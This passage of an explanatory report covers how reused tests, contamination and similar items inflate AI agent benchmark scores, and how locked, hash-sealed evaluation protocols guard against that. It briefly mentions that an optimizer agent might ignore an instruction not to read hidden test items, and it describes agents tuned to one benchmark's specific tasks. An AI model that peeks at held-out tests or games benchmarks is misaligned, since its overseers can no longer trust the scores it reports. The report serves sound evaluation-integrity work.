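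Other researchers have also found gains that carried over to new items. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports that a harness from its second search scored 58.6% on 112 held-out scenarios, seven points above the default agent, and that a harness from its first search scored slightly higher. *RRSI* (2026), which constrains its search to discourage overfitting, improved on every set of tasks in both runs, including the held-out sets. In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), Kim, Seo and colleagues found a gain of 25 points on test questions about criminal charges when the agent had one attempt at each. Most of the gain came from questions that the original agent could already answer some of the time, and it shrank to three points when the agent had 64 attempts at each question. Succeeding more often on the first attempt is still an improvement. These results make it hard to argue that harness search only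 memorises its tasks, but the researchers needed separate test items to show this.

### Why ImageNet and Kaggle held up

Repeated looks at a test don't always do as much damage as the worst-case formulas allow. Damage on that scale would have made machine learning's most popular benchmarks useless years ago, but two large studies from 2019 found that they were still useful.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Researchers had been tuning models on the old sets for almost a decade. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set. These drops initially appear to result from that tuning.

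But the models kept almost exactly the same order, and the more accurate ones tended to lose less. Each point of improvement on the old sets corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. If years of tuning had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most earlier results to learn from.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They made three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs, varying how many human labellers had selected each picture. Average accuracy was about 14 points higher on the easiest version than on the hardest. They couldn't rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would matter less for ranking models than for predicting how often a model will be right.

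Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner comparison. It divides each test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, but Kaggle reveals the private scores only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the best submissions, which had the most opportunity to fit the public part, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

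There are exceptions. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows competitions in which public and private scores differed widely, but it selected those with the largest gaps, so they don't show how common the problem is. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites an experiment in which one model, deliberately tuned on the test data, reached the top ranks of a set of leaderboards. The 2019 studies are still strong evidence against treating every reused test as worthless, because they show that ordinary practice did little harm on the benchmarks they examined.

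### Small suites and readable transcripts

The size of the test explains part of the difference. In the table of expected best scores, the best of twenty equally good versions gains less than one point on 10,000 items, about the size of the effect that Roelofs and colleagues found among top submissions. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting. Five of the Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy had unusually large gaps between public and private scores. One had a faulty split, three had a public or private set of 90 to 209 items, and one had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as cases of adaptive overfitting, partly because small test sets give noisy scores anyway, a weakness that a suite of fifty items shares.

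Test set size can't be the whole explanation, though. The busiest competition in the study received more than 35,000 submissions on a public test set of about 249,000 items. The worst-case formula for adaptive reuse allows an error of tens of points at those numbers, so contestants evidently didn't use the feedback in the most damaging way. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers often follow something like the Ladder without meaning to, because they build only on clear improvements. The similarity between models that Mania and colleagues measured would also help keep the error down.

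Coarse feedback probably protected Kaggle, where contestants saw a score but not the correct answers. It is a weaker explanation for ImageNet, because most researchers developed their models on a validation set whose pictures and labels they could inspect. But they lacked an easy way to put what they saw into a model. Recht and colleagues note that the standard method trained every model on the same fixed training set, which limited the range of possible models. An agent's developer, however, can read a failed transcript and add a sentence to the instructions that fixes that one item.

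Small agent suites therefore lack several of the protections that large image benchmarks had. None of these studies varied an agent suite's size and the detail of its feedback separately, so how much each contributes is still a matter of judgement. Hiding the items may also not be enough on a small test. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition built around abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same hidden set of 100 tasks by 2024. The organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting even though no contestant had seen the tasks.

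Reading transcripts also helps developers fix real faults, a benefit the formulas leave out. A fix may help with many requests outside the suite, or it may work only for one item's wording. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a proposal by Arora and Zhang for telling these cases apart. They ask how much information it would take to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test. A general repair to the way an agent detects finished commands takes little information to describe, while a hundred lines of lessons about particular tasks take much more. Both kinds of change can raise the score on the old items by the same amount, so developers need new items to find out which made the agent better.

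## What does a locked train, validation and test protocol require?

Shamseldein deferred a locked protocol for Grid-Mind to future work. Such a protocol is mostly record-keeping that a team can do itself. The order of the steps matters because each one fixes a decision that people could otherwise make after seeing the results.

### The procedure

1. State the claim and the population of requests it covers, such as choosing the right tool for connection requests that utility engineers write in English. A team with a vague claim, such as "automates grid studies", can narrow it later to whatever the agent turned out to do well.

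2. List everything that anyone could tune. For an agent, this means the model's weights, the instructions, lessons, tool descriptions, routing rules and thresholds, and smaller settings such as the limit on steps. The grader belongs on the list too, since a more lenient grader raises the score without improving the agent. Anything missing from the list can change after the freeze without anyone noticing.

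3. Split the items into training, validation and test sets, keeping items from the same source or template together. Otherwise the test may contain reworded copies of training items. The names of the sets vary, so readers should check what the researchers did with each one. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026), for example, the set called DEV serves only for an audit.

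4. Seal the test set before development begins. The team records a cryptographic hash of the file, gives the file to a custodian and logs every access. This does little good if the developers wrote the test items, because they already know what is in the file.

5. Develop on the training items and choose between versions on the validation items. Developers can read training transcripts as often as they like, but for validation they should preferably see only a total score for each version. The winner's validation score is still the best of several, so it can't stand in for the test score. If the validation set is very small, the team will also often pick the wrong version.

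6. Write down the metric, the exclusions and the number of runs before opening the test. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, gives similar advice on software that helps doctors find abnormalities in scans. It tells manufacturers to fix the outcome measures and the scoring process before the evaluation starts. Kapoor and colleagues found that the developers of one coding agent had left out one benchmark task and those of a web agent had left out eight. There can be good reasons for leaving a task out, but unless the rule came first, nobody can tell whether the agent's failure was one of them.

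7. Freeze the agent, including the exact model version, the harness and the contents of its memory, and record a hash of the files. For agents that operate a computer, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds the operating system, the applications and the harness's software packages. An update to any of these can change the score.

8. Open the test once, run the agent and report every run. If a team can quietly start again after a bad run, it is back to choosing the best of several scores. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which sets out a way of auditing AI research agents, therefore counts every audit that anyone starts, even an incomplete one.

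9. After any later change to the agent, treat the opened test as validation data and get a new test. Under this rule, Shamseldein would have needed new scenarios for Grid-Mind's final score.

### Sealing the test set

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash, and changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash. SHA-256, a common choice, is designed so that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. A team can publish the hash on the day it seals the test without giving away any items. After the test, anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has swapped an item. The publication date should come from a record the team doesn't control, such as an email in an outsider's inbox.

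If a file is short or predictable, someone could guess its contents and check each guess against the hash. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, prevents this with a secret string called a salt. Each forecaster hashes its predictions together with the salt, submits the hash before the deadline, and reveals the predictions and the salt afterwards. A test set built from templates also needs a salt, because someone could guess its contents.

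A hash shows that the test items haven't changed, but not whether anyone has read them. The team therefore also needs a custodian, ideally one who gains nothing from a high score, and a log of who opened the file, when and why.

A researcher with no colleague to act as custodian can use software for part of the job. Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, tested what AI models learn about fluid flow in three studies. In the last two, the program that loaded the test data opened it only if the final evaluation script was running and Modgil's written plan was on record and unaltered. Someone determined to cheat could edit such a program, so it protects mainly against accidents and temptation. In the third study, the plan required at least four of five newly trained models to pass one of the tests. Three did, so Modgil reported the hypothesis as partially supported. Someone who chose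 the threshold afterwards might have called three out of five a success.

A team can also freeze the system before creating the test, so no test cases can leak during development. Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *HydroJEV* for a system that judges whether an alarm in a water network comes from a cyberattack, a physical fault, normal operation or a faulty sensor. In each round they fixed the design, recorded hashes of the code and the analysis script, and only then generated the test cases by simulation. They analysed each test set once and then used it only as development data.

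This let them keep improving the system without reusing a test. They used the second-round cases to design a way of combining a fast model with a slower reviewer, then checked it on the third round. For the fourth round they generated 400 new cases, half from kinds of event they had not used in any earlier design work. The combination let the slower reviewer skip 35–38% of the cases with no loss of accuracy. That result is much stronger evidence than the second-round figures, because the researchers had designed the combination using the second-round cases.

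### When something goes wrong during the test

If a test run crashes halfway through, the team has to decide whether it may start again. The software described in *FLMNet* (2026), a paper on predicting clicks, records a receipt for each model before computing the test score and will not run again after an interruption. This strict rule is hard to apply when an agent depends on another company's servers for hours at a time, because one dropped connection could waste the whole test.

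Under Trashchenkov's rule for the power-systems benchmark, the software retries an item only if the infrastructure failed, for example because the model's provider returned an error. A poor or missing answer from the agent does not trigger a retry. The software also records the number of attempts and reports the scores with and without retries. The team should define infrastructure failure before the test, because otherwise it may count a timeout caused by a slow agent as one.

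The grader can be wrong too. On one of Trashchenkov's held-out items, three agents correctly located a network fault, but the grader marked them all wrong because of an off-by-one error. The benchmark's checks missed the error because the reference solution used the same faulty code. Trashchenkov now treats a failure shared by every agent as a sign that the item may be faulty, though this sign becomes less useful as items get harder and genuine failures become more common.

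If a team finds such an error after opening its test, it can correct the grader, rescore the saved answers without running the agent again, and publish both scores. It should check some of the passes as well as the failures, because correcting failures can only raise the score.

### Why agents are harder to lock than classifiers

Unlike an image classifier, an agent with a memory can use its work on earlier test items to answer later ones, so its score can depend on the order of the items. Grid-Mind, for example, stores its completed studies and capacity searches and adds relevant ones to the model's instructions in later sessions. If the third item in a test asked for the maximum load at bus 14 and the ninth asked the same thing in other words, the agent could answer the ninth from memory.

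The usual remedy is to restore the frozen memory before each item. The reset should come between conversations, not within them, because some requests refer to an earlier result in the same conversation. To test a claim that the agent learns during use, the team should instead run whole sequences of requests, starting each sequence from the same memory.

The test environment can also carry information over. Kapoor and colleagues describe a copy of Reddit, used in the web benchmark WebArena, that limits how often an agent can post. Agents are much more likely to fail the posting tasks if testers run those tasks one after another.

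Many agents also call a model hosted by another company, which can update or withdraw it at any time. An agent's harness can depend closely on that model. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had AI models improve an agent's harness, then ran it with models it had not been built around. On questions about company documents, the best set of harnesses closed 67% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one. With two other models, the same harnesses closed 46% and 17%. An ordinary update would probably matter less than a switch to another company's model, but the team should still request a dated model version where the provider offers one and run the test soon after the freeze.

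Finally, a developer can learn more about what to fix from a failed transcript than from a misclassified picture. A custodian can therefore return only the total score and withhold the transcripts until the team retires the test. Trashchenkov publishes only summary results from held-out runs, because results for single items would reveal the answers.

### A hidden test with limited feedback

HarnessOpt-Bench is a good example of a locked protocol, although an AI model takes the developer's role. This model, called the optimizer, receives a simple agent and tries to improve the agent's harness. The benchmark has four kinds of task, including command-line work and research in a fixed collection of documents. The table shows what the optimizer can see when working on the questions about company documents.

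| Set | Items | What the optimizer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Development (used for training) | 49 | Each item, its result and the full transcript |
| Validation | 98 | The total score only |
| Test | 99 | Nothing until it has submitted its final harness |

The optimizer can request up to 100 evaluations on each of the first two sets, but it gets only enough runs to go through each set four times. The limit on runs mattered more, since the median optimizer made only eight requests but used 83% of its allowed runs.

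The test items and the software that enforces these limits are not on the optimizer's machine. This is safer than telling the optimizer not to look, because an agent that can search its own machine might ignore the instruction. A team could do the same for human developers, with a server that returns validation scores and counts requests.

Ursekar and colleagues found that in 115 of 162 runs, the final harness scored lower on the test set than the best validation score the optimizer had seen. If those validation scores had been fair estimates and the two sets equally hard, only about half of the test scores would have been lower. Choosing the highest validation score is one likely cause. But all the runs on a task share the same items, so a slightly harder test set would also have lowered many scores together, and Ursekar and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations. Either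 way, the best validation score would have been too optimistic to publish.

The researchers scored all 180 final harnesses in the main experiment on the same four test sets. Despite the rule about opening a test once, this reuse did no harm, because no optimizer received test results for any harness before submitting its own. A test becomes less reliable when information from it reaches the people or programs still changing the agent, so several teams can take the same sealed test if none of them sees any results until all have frozen their agents. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an occasional public exam on this plan, with the items and testing software released afterwards.

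Limiting the feedback may hinder developers less than they fear. The optimizers requested full transcripts in only seven of the 180 runs, and the ones that spent more of their actions reading evaluation output tended to improve the harness less. This is only a correlation, and the optimizers could still see which development items had failed. But it suggests that a developer who can study the training items in detail may need only a single validation score.

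Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that the lock has limits. Repeated feedback from a fixed set of items can still reward tricks that work only on those items. The tasks also come from existing benchmarks, and if a model was trained on some of them, hiding them now won't undo that.

### How different should the test items be?

A sealed test can still be too narrow to support the claim. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels of generality, say what a benchmark should hold out at each, and check 17 agent benchmarks against this standard. The examples in the table apply their levels to the library agent.

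| What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Example for a library agent | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | New items of the same kind | New renewal requests | 1 of 1 |
| One task as conditions change | Items from changed conditions | Renewals after a website redesign | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Whole tasks | Booking a study room | 1 of 8 |
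| Tasks in many domains | Whole domains | Planning a train journey | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable holdout, even though Kapoor and colleagues gave credit to designers who just said they planned one. Seven had no holdout and no stated plan for one. The researchers sometimes had to guess which level a benchmark was meant for, so another reader might classify a few differently.

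WebArena shows why the level matters. In 2024 an agent called STeP led the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. STeP's developers had written rules for the specific tasks in the benchmark. For instance, to open a user's profile on the benchmark's copy of Reddit, the agent added a fixed ending to the web address. That rule would break if the site changed its addresses, and it would not help on an unfamiliar site. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this design made sense for STeP's developers, who wanted to handle a known set of tasks. But the score was misleading as a measure of how well the agent could use the web.

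Several benchmarks from 2026 do hide their test items, though mostly at the first two levels:

- Trashchenkov's held-out cases put new numbers into known kinds of task, so a developer can prepare for every kind. All three agents in the first comparison scored at least as well on them as on the public cases.
- *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), which covers other power-grid studies, allows for a sealed version in which a separate host hides the answers, the random seeds and the grader. The public software runs the open version.
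- In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), an agent has up to seven and a half hours to write a particle-physics analysis. The evaluators then freeze it and run it on many simulated datasets, each with a different hidden true value, so an analysis tuned to one answer would fail on the rest.

*LLM Olympiad* would keep even the kinds of task secret until scoring begins. Tests across several domains still seem uncommon. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examined HAL, a public leaderboard covering nine benchmarks, and found that 11 of its 13 agents had results on only one of them.

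### A locked test for a grid-connection agent

Suppose a team is starting work on an agent like Grid-Mind and wants to claim that it chooses the right tool for written connection requests, from utilities it has not worked with and on grids it has not seen. The team could divide the material like this:

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid models | IEEE 14-bus and 30-bus | IEEE 57-bus | IEEE 118-bus and a larger grid |
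| Kinds of request | Grid-Mind's nine kinds | The same nine | The same nine, plus some new kinds scored separately |
| Authors | The developers and a language model | Engineers at one utility | Engineers at several other utilities |
| Items | As many as are useful | About 100 | At least 207 |

The larger grid could be ACTIVSg2000, a synthetic 2,000-bus network that Shamseldein names for future work. Grid-Mind could not use this division, because Shamseldein has already run it on all four IEEE grids. The engineers who write the test items should know what a connection assessment involves but not see the agent's list of tools, or they may write requests to suit it. The nine kinds should appear in roughly the proportions in which utilities receive them. In Grid-Mind's benchmark, 30% of the scenarios lacked a detail, and a different share would have changed the total.

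The figure of 207 comes from the standard formula for the margin of error of a percentage. For an expected accuracy p and a 95% margin of d either way, the number of items is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.84 and d = 0.05, this gives 206.5, which rounds up to 207 items. Fifty items would give a margin of about ten points. A margin of two and a half points takes 827 items, about four times as many as a five-point margin. The team also doesn't know the accuracy in advance. If it turns out to be 70%, a five-point margin needs 323 items, and the worst case, 50%, needs 385.

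The formula treats every item as an independent draw, but items from the same engineer may not be independent. Suppose each engineer writes ten requests and the agent's results on one engineer's requests have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction from survey statistics multiplies the number of items by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9, which raises it from 207 to 393. The problem is more severe for grids. A test on only two grids gives little idea of how much accuracy varies from one grid to another, however many requests the team collects.

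Running each of the 207 items three times is worthwhile because it averages out differences between runs, but it is less informative than testing 621 different items. If the agent always does the same thing on the same item, the extra runs add no information about how it handles other requests. Results for each kind of request will also be imprecise. If the 207 items are spread evenly over nine kinds, each kind has 23 items, and the margin of error at 84% accuracy is about 15 points.

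### What this costs a small team

Computing costs little compared with the rest of the protocol for an agent like this. Grid-Mind's benchmark run cost about $0.002 and took 16 seconds per scenario, so three runs of 207 items would cost less than $1.50 and take under three hours. Modgil's three studies used about 70 hours on one consumer graphics card. Agents that work for hours on each item can cost far more to run.

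Writing the items takes the most time. If an engineer needs half an hour to write a request and check the right answer, 207 items take about a hundred hours, and the team needs that time again to replace the test after retiring it. Simulation can reduce the work where a program can compute the correct answer, as it did for Mu and colleagues. It helps less with the wording of requests, which is what an agent that talks to engineers most needs to handle.

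She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied 574 past runs of an internal benchmark for a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. By choosing questions to suit each run, they could estimate the full benchmark's score to within about one point on average from 200 questions, 38.5% of the total. This is a good way to run routine validation with fewer questions, but it still estimates the score on the same benchmark, so it can't correct for anything the developers have already learned from those questions.

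A small team can save more by making everyday decisions on validation items and keeping the locked test for a major release or a published claim. If it collects 600 items at once, it can split them into three locked batches of 200 and open one for each test, so it doesn't have to organise the writing again each time. A team whose agent is already in use can freeze a version and take the next few hundred real requests as the test. Those requests come from the right population and the developers can't have seen them, although someone still has to work out the correct answers.

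## Why does zero shared text not make two suites independent?

Two suites can have no wording in common and still call for the same fixes. A change that helps an agent pass the first suite will then raise its score on the second. The second score is therefore weak evidence of how the agent handles kinds of requests that neither suite contains. Searching for shared text is still worth doing because it can find copied items. Shamseldein found no messages in common between Grid-Mind's two suites, but the suites could still be closely dependent.

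### What overlap checks compare

Exact matching compares whole items character by character. It almost never flags two unrelated items by mistake, but it misses a copy if someone has changed a single word.

An n-gram check looks for shorter runs of text that two items share. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI defined contamination as a shared run of 13 words (a 13-gram) for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) judged such checks by whether the flagged items had helped the model, comparing its score on a whole benchmark with its score on the unflagged part. Checks that looked only for runs longer than eight tokens (words or pieces of words) missed items that had helped. But short runs also turn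 up in unrelated items. In an example from Yang and colleagues, two different algebra questions match because both offer the answers "True, True", "False, False" and so on.

Embedding similarity is meant to compare meaning. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts about similar things, and a program scores how close two lists are, with 1 the closest. Someone then has to choose a cut-off above which two texts count as a match. Yang and colleagues found that no single cut-off worked across exam subjects. A value of 0.8 suited abstract algebra but missed many reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 flagged many algebra questions that merely looked alike.

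They also measured how well the checks detected reworded questions. They took 100 pairs consisting of a question and its reworded version, and 100 random pairs, from three exam subjects. The n-gram check, set to runs of ten words, found none of the reworded pairs. An English embedding model found most of the English rewordings but almost none of the questions that a language model had translated into Chinese. The best method used embeddings to make a shortlist and then asked GPT-4 whether the two questions were the same.

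Missed copies can raise scores a lot. After training on reworded test questions, a small model, Llama 2 13B, improved from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on a set of school maths problems. The training was extreme, with sixteen passes over reworded versions of the test itself, so these gains show what is possible rather than what is typical. Milder cases occur by accident. For example, one maths benchmark's test set includes a question about how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and its own training set includes one about how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

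### Two requests and one lesson

Items can also be dependent without being versions of the same question. Suppose a developer's training suite contains this request:

"Please run a connection study for 60 MW at bus 42."

The test suite contains this one:

"Our client owns land next to bus 97 and hopes to hook up a 25-megawatt project there. Will the network cope?"

Neither writer says what they want to connect. A careful reader might still not call the two requests duplicates, because they share only the words "a" and "bus" and concern different places and amounts of power. Grid-Mind distinguishes six types of connection, including loads, solar farms and batteries, and the type affects which studies it runs. An agent that guesses will be wrong on both requests. If the developer reads the first failure and adds the lesson "Ask what is being connected before starting a study", the agent will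 handle both correctly.

The requests "Connect a 60 MW solar farm at bus 42" and "Connect a 60 MW solar farm at bus 420" share their first eight words, but the IEEE 118-bus network has no bus 420. The agent should study the first request and question the second, and a lesson about invalid bus numbers would help with only the second.

| | Different words, same lesson | Similar words, different lessons |
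|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | No match | No match |
| Shared run of eight words | No match | Match |
| Embedding similarity | Depends on the cut-off | Very probably a match |
| Does one lesson fix both? | Yes | No |

The lesson about connection types would help any engineer who forgets to mention the type, but the benchmark score may overstate how much. In Grid-Mind's benchmark, five of the fifty scenarios leave out the type, so an agent that learns to ask can gain ten percentage points. If only one in fifty real requests leaves it out, the same lesson would add only two points in real use.

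### Training on half of a benchmark

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of dependence in the training of language models. It defines a semantic duplicate as a training item with the same logical structure as a test item, so that learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. A harder training problem that includes the test problem counts as a duplicate, but an easier one that covers only part of it doesn't.

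The researchers looked for semantic duplicates in about 260 gigabytes of the published training data of Olmo 3, a language model. They used embeddings to find candidates and another language model to judge them. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming set. The judge sometimes missed duplicates that the researchers had found by hand, so the 76% figure is probably too low.

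The researchers then ran standard filters on the confirmed pairs. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data, which may have removed some of the easiest duplicates, so the filters might catch more in raw text.

To find out whether semantic duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on artificial semantic duplicates of one half, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then tested it on both halves and, as a control, on a different benchmark meant to require similar abilities. The ranges in the table cover different ways of making the duplicates.

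| Benchmark | Before training | Half with duplicates | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.0% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3%, then 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1%, then 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, then 67.0% |

On MuSR, the score rose by at least 20 points on the unseen half, as much as on the half with duplicates. The model can't have memorised the unseen answers, so it must have learned something that works on murder mysteries of this type. Training on non-duplicate texts with similar embeddings changed the score by less than three points, so similarity of topic alone doesn't explain the gain.

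It is less clear whether the model also became better at solving mysteries in general. Its score stayed flat on the control for MuSR, another set of detective stories, which suggests that the skill was narrow. But Olmo 3 scored 28% on that set before training, and guessing gives about 24%. A model that close to guessing may improve somewhat without its score changing. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this and call the flat control weak evidence.

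The other two benchmarks don't show the same pattern. Semantic duplicates didn't help on ZebraLogic, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score by more than eight points. On MBPP, the unseen half gained seven points but the control gained nearly twelve, so the model seems to have learned something about programming that was useful elsewhere. Olmo 3's original training data also contained copies or semantic duplicates of both benchmarks, so their "unseen" halves were not entirely unseen.

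A further experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that about four in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given test item, so they mixed duplicates of half of MuSR into ordinary training data at that rate per item. After ten passes over the data, the three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse during training.

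There is therefore good evidence that training on items related to one half of a suite can steeply raise scores on the unseen half. The evidence on whether such gains carry over to other suites is much weaker, and the answer seems to differ between subjects.

### The same problem in harness search

Those experiments changed a model's weights, whereas an agent's developer usually changes the harness. *RRSI* studied harness changes, and its results bear directly on the value of held-out items from the same suite. It used software to search for a better harness on 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. It then tested each final harness on 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and on three benchmarks of professional work from other sources. The model, Claude Opus 4.8, stayed the same throughout.

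| Harness | 120 tasks used in the search | 40 held-out tasks, same suite | Average of three other suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Search without constraints | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Search without constraints gained 3.4 points on the tasks it practised on, 2.0 on the held-out legal tasks and 0.6 on the other suites. Someone who saw only the first two figures would conclude that most of the improvement was general. The six searches also look about equally successful on the held-out tasks, where they gained between 1.6 and 2.3 points. On the other suites, one search gained almost four points and two ended below the harness they started from.

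Some of this may be noise. AHE's loss of half a point on the other suites is too small to mean much, and a test of 40 tasks can't separate methods that differ by less than a point. The suites also leave different amounts of room for improvement, since the original harness scored nearly 90 on legal tasks and about 40 elsewhere. The researchers designed the winning method themselves, so others need to confirm its lead. The contrast between the last two columns also appears in the other methods, so it doesn't depend on that lead.

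Before RRSI tests an edit, a language model checks it for copied content and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. RRSI also limits how many changes the search can make at once and steers it away from ideas that have already failed. When the researchers removed these constraints but kept the check for copied content, the average score on the other suites fell from 43.6 to 41.9, so rejecting edits that mention the benchmark was not enough to get the full gain. An instruction can contain no benchmark-specific details and still suit only the way one suite sets its tasks.

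### Items from the same author

People who write many test items develop habits. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three sets of questions and sentences by paid writers and found that a few people had written most of each set. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one of 84 writers had produced 24% of the items.

The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to predict who had written each item, and it identified the most prolific writers well in two of the three sets. They then split the items by writer, so that the people who wrote the test questions had written none of the training questions. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size for all five groups of writers they tried. In the other two sets, accuracy fell for only about half of the groups.

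To check whether some writers simply ask harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's items into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and another question set. If the questions had just been hard, a few examples should have made little difference. Accuracy on the third set barely changed, perhaps because that set was far larger and its items were spread more evenly among writers.

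A modern agent doesn't learn from its developer's items the way BERT did, so these figures may not carry over. But a developer's habits can still affect the agent through the harness. A developer who always writes "MW" and puts the bus number last may write a parsing rule that works only for requests in that form. If the same person also writes the test, every item will fit the rule.

Replacing the person with a language model doesn't necessarily help. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts for a translation test, with instructions to vary the topics, lengths and styles. Each model's texts still resembled one another, even across topics, more than they resembled the other models' texts.

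Each model also did better on its own test. When an independent program scored the translations, a model placed 0.09 to 0.24 places higher, in a ranking of three, on its own test than on the other models' tests. When the model that wrote the test also graded it, the advantage grew to 0.26 to 0.55 places. This was partly because a model asked to write a text together with its translation tended to produce texts it could translate well. A developer who has one model write both the requests and the correct answers may get a test that is similarly easy for that model.

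Xu and colleagues chose languages such as Bemba and Aymara, in which models have a narrow range. They argue that the effect is minimal in languages that models handle well, so style alone may matter little for grid requests in English. The list of situations to cover matters more, because a model that generates both suites from the same task description will tend to put the same difficulties in both.

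### How similar items shrink a sample

Similar items also make a score less precise than the same number of unrelated items would. If five scenarios all leave out the type of connection, one missing rule can make an agent fail all five, and the fifth failure then adds almost no information to the first four.

The correction that raised the locked test from 207 items to 393 is called the design effect. For equal groups of m similar items, where ρ is the correlation between the results of two items in the same group, it is

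1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of items by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated items that would give an equally precise score. Fifty items in nine equal groups have an m of about 5.6. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4.6 × 0.5, or about 3.3, so the fifty items give a score about as precise as 15 unrelated items would. The table shows other values, with the 95% margin of error for an agent that scores 84%.

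| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of items | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50 | ±10 points |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 34 | ±12 points |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 23 | ±15 points |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 15 | ±18 points |
| 1 | 5.6 | 9 | ±24 points |

Grid-Mind's benchmark also has fifty scenarios of nine kinds, with four to eight of each, and the published counts allow a rough estimate of ρ. For the run that scored 84%, the usual analysis-of-variance formula gives a ρ of about 0.08, so the loss of information was modest. Before Shamseldein tightened the clarification rule, ρ was much higher, about 0.4 if the agent's results on the other kinds of request were the same before the change as after it. At that ρ, the fifty scenarios gave about as much information as 18 independent ones.

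The estimates are imprecise because they come from only nine small groups, but the difference makes sense. A missing rule produces failures in blocks, and adding the rule removes the block. The value in the final run is low because the developer had already found and repaired such a fault. A new agent may again fail in blocks on kinds of request that the developer hasn't considered, so the low value is a poor guide to how uncertain its score would be on those requests.

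This correction is appropriate when the groups are a sample from a larger collection, such as all the kinds of request that engineers might send. If the claim covers only these nine kinds, in these proportions, differences between the kinds don't widen the margin because the kinds aren't a sample of anything. Items within a kind can still be related, for example if they come from the same template.

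*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests whether agents notice that access restrictions are hiding documents they need. Its 72 tasks are explicitly grouped by template, with four variants of each of 18 templates. If results within a template had a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the 72 tasks would be worth about 29 independent ones. If agents always passed or failed all four variants together, the tasks would be worth 18.

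### Better checks than comparing text

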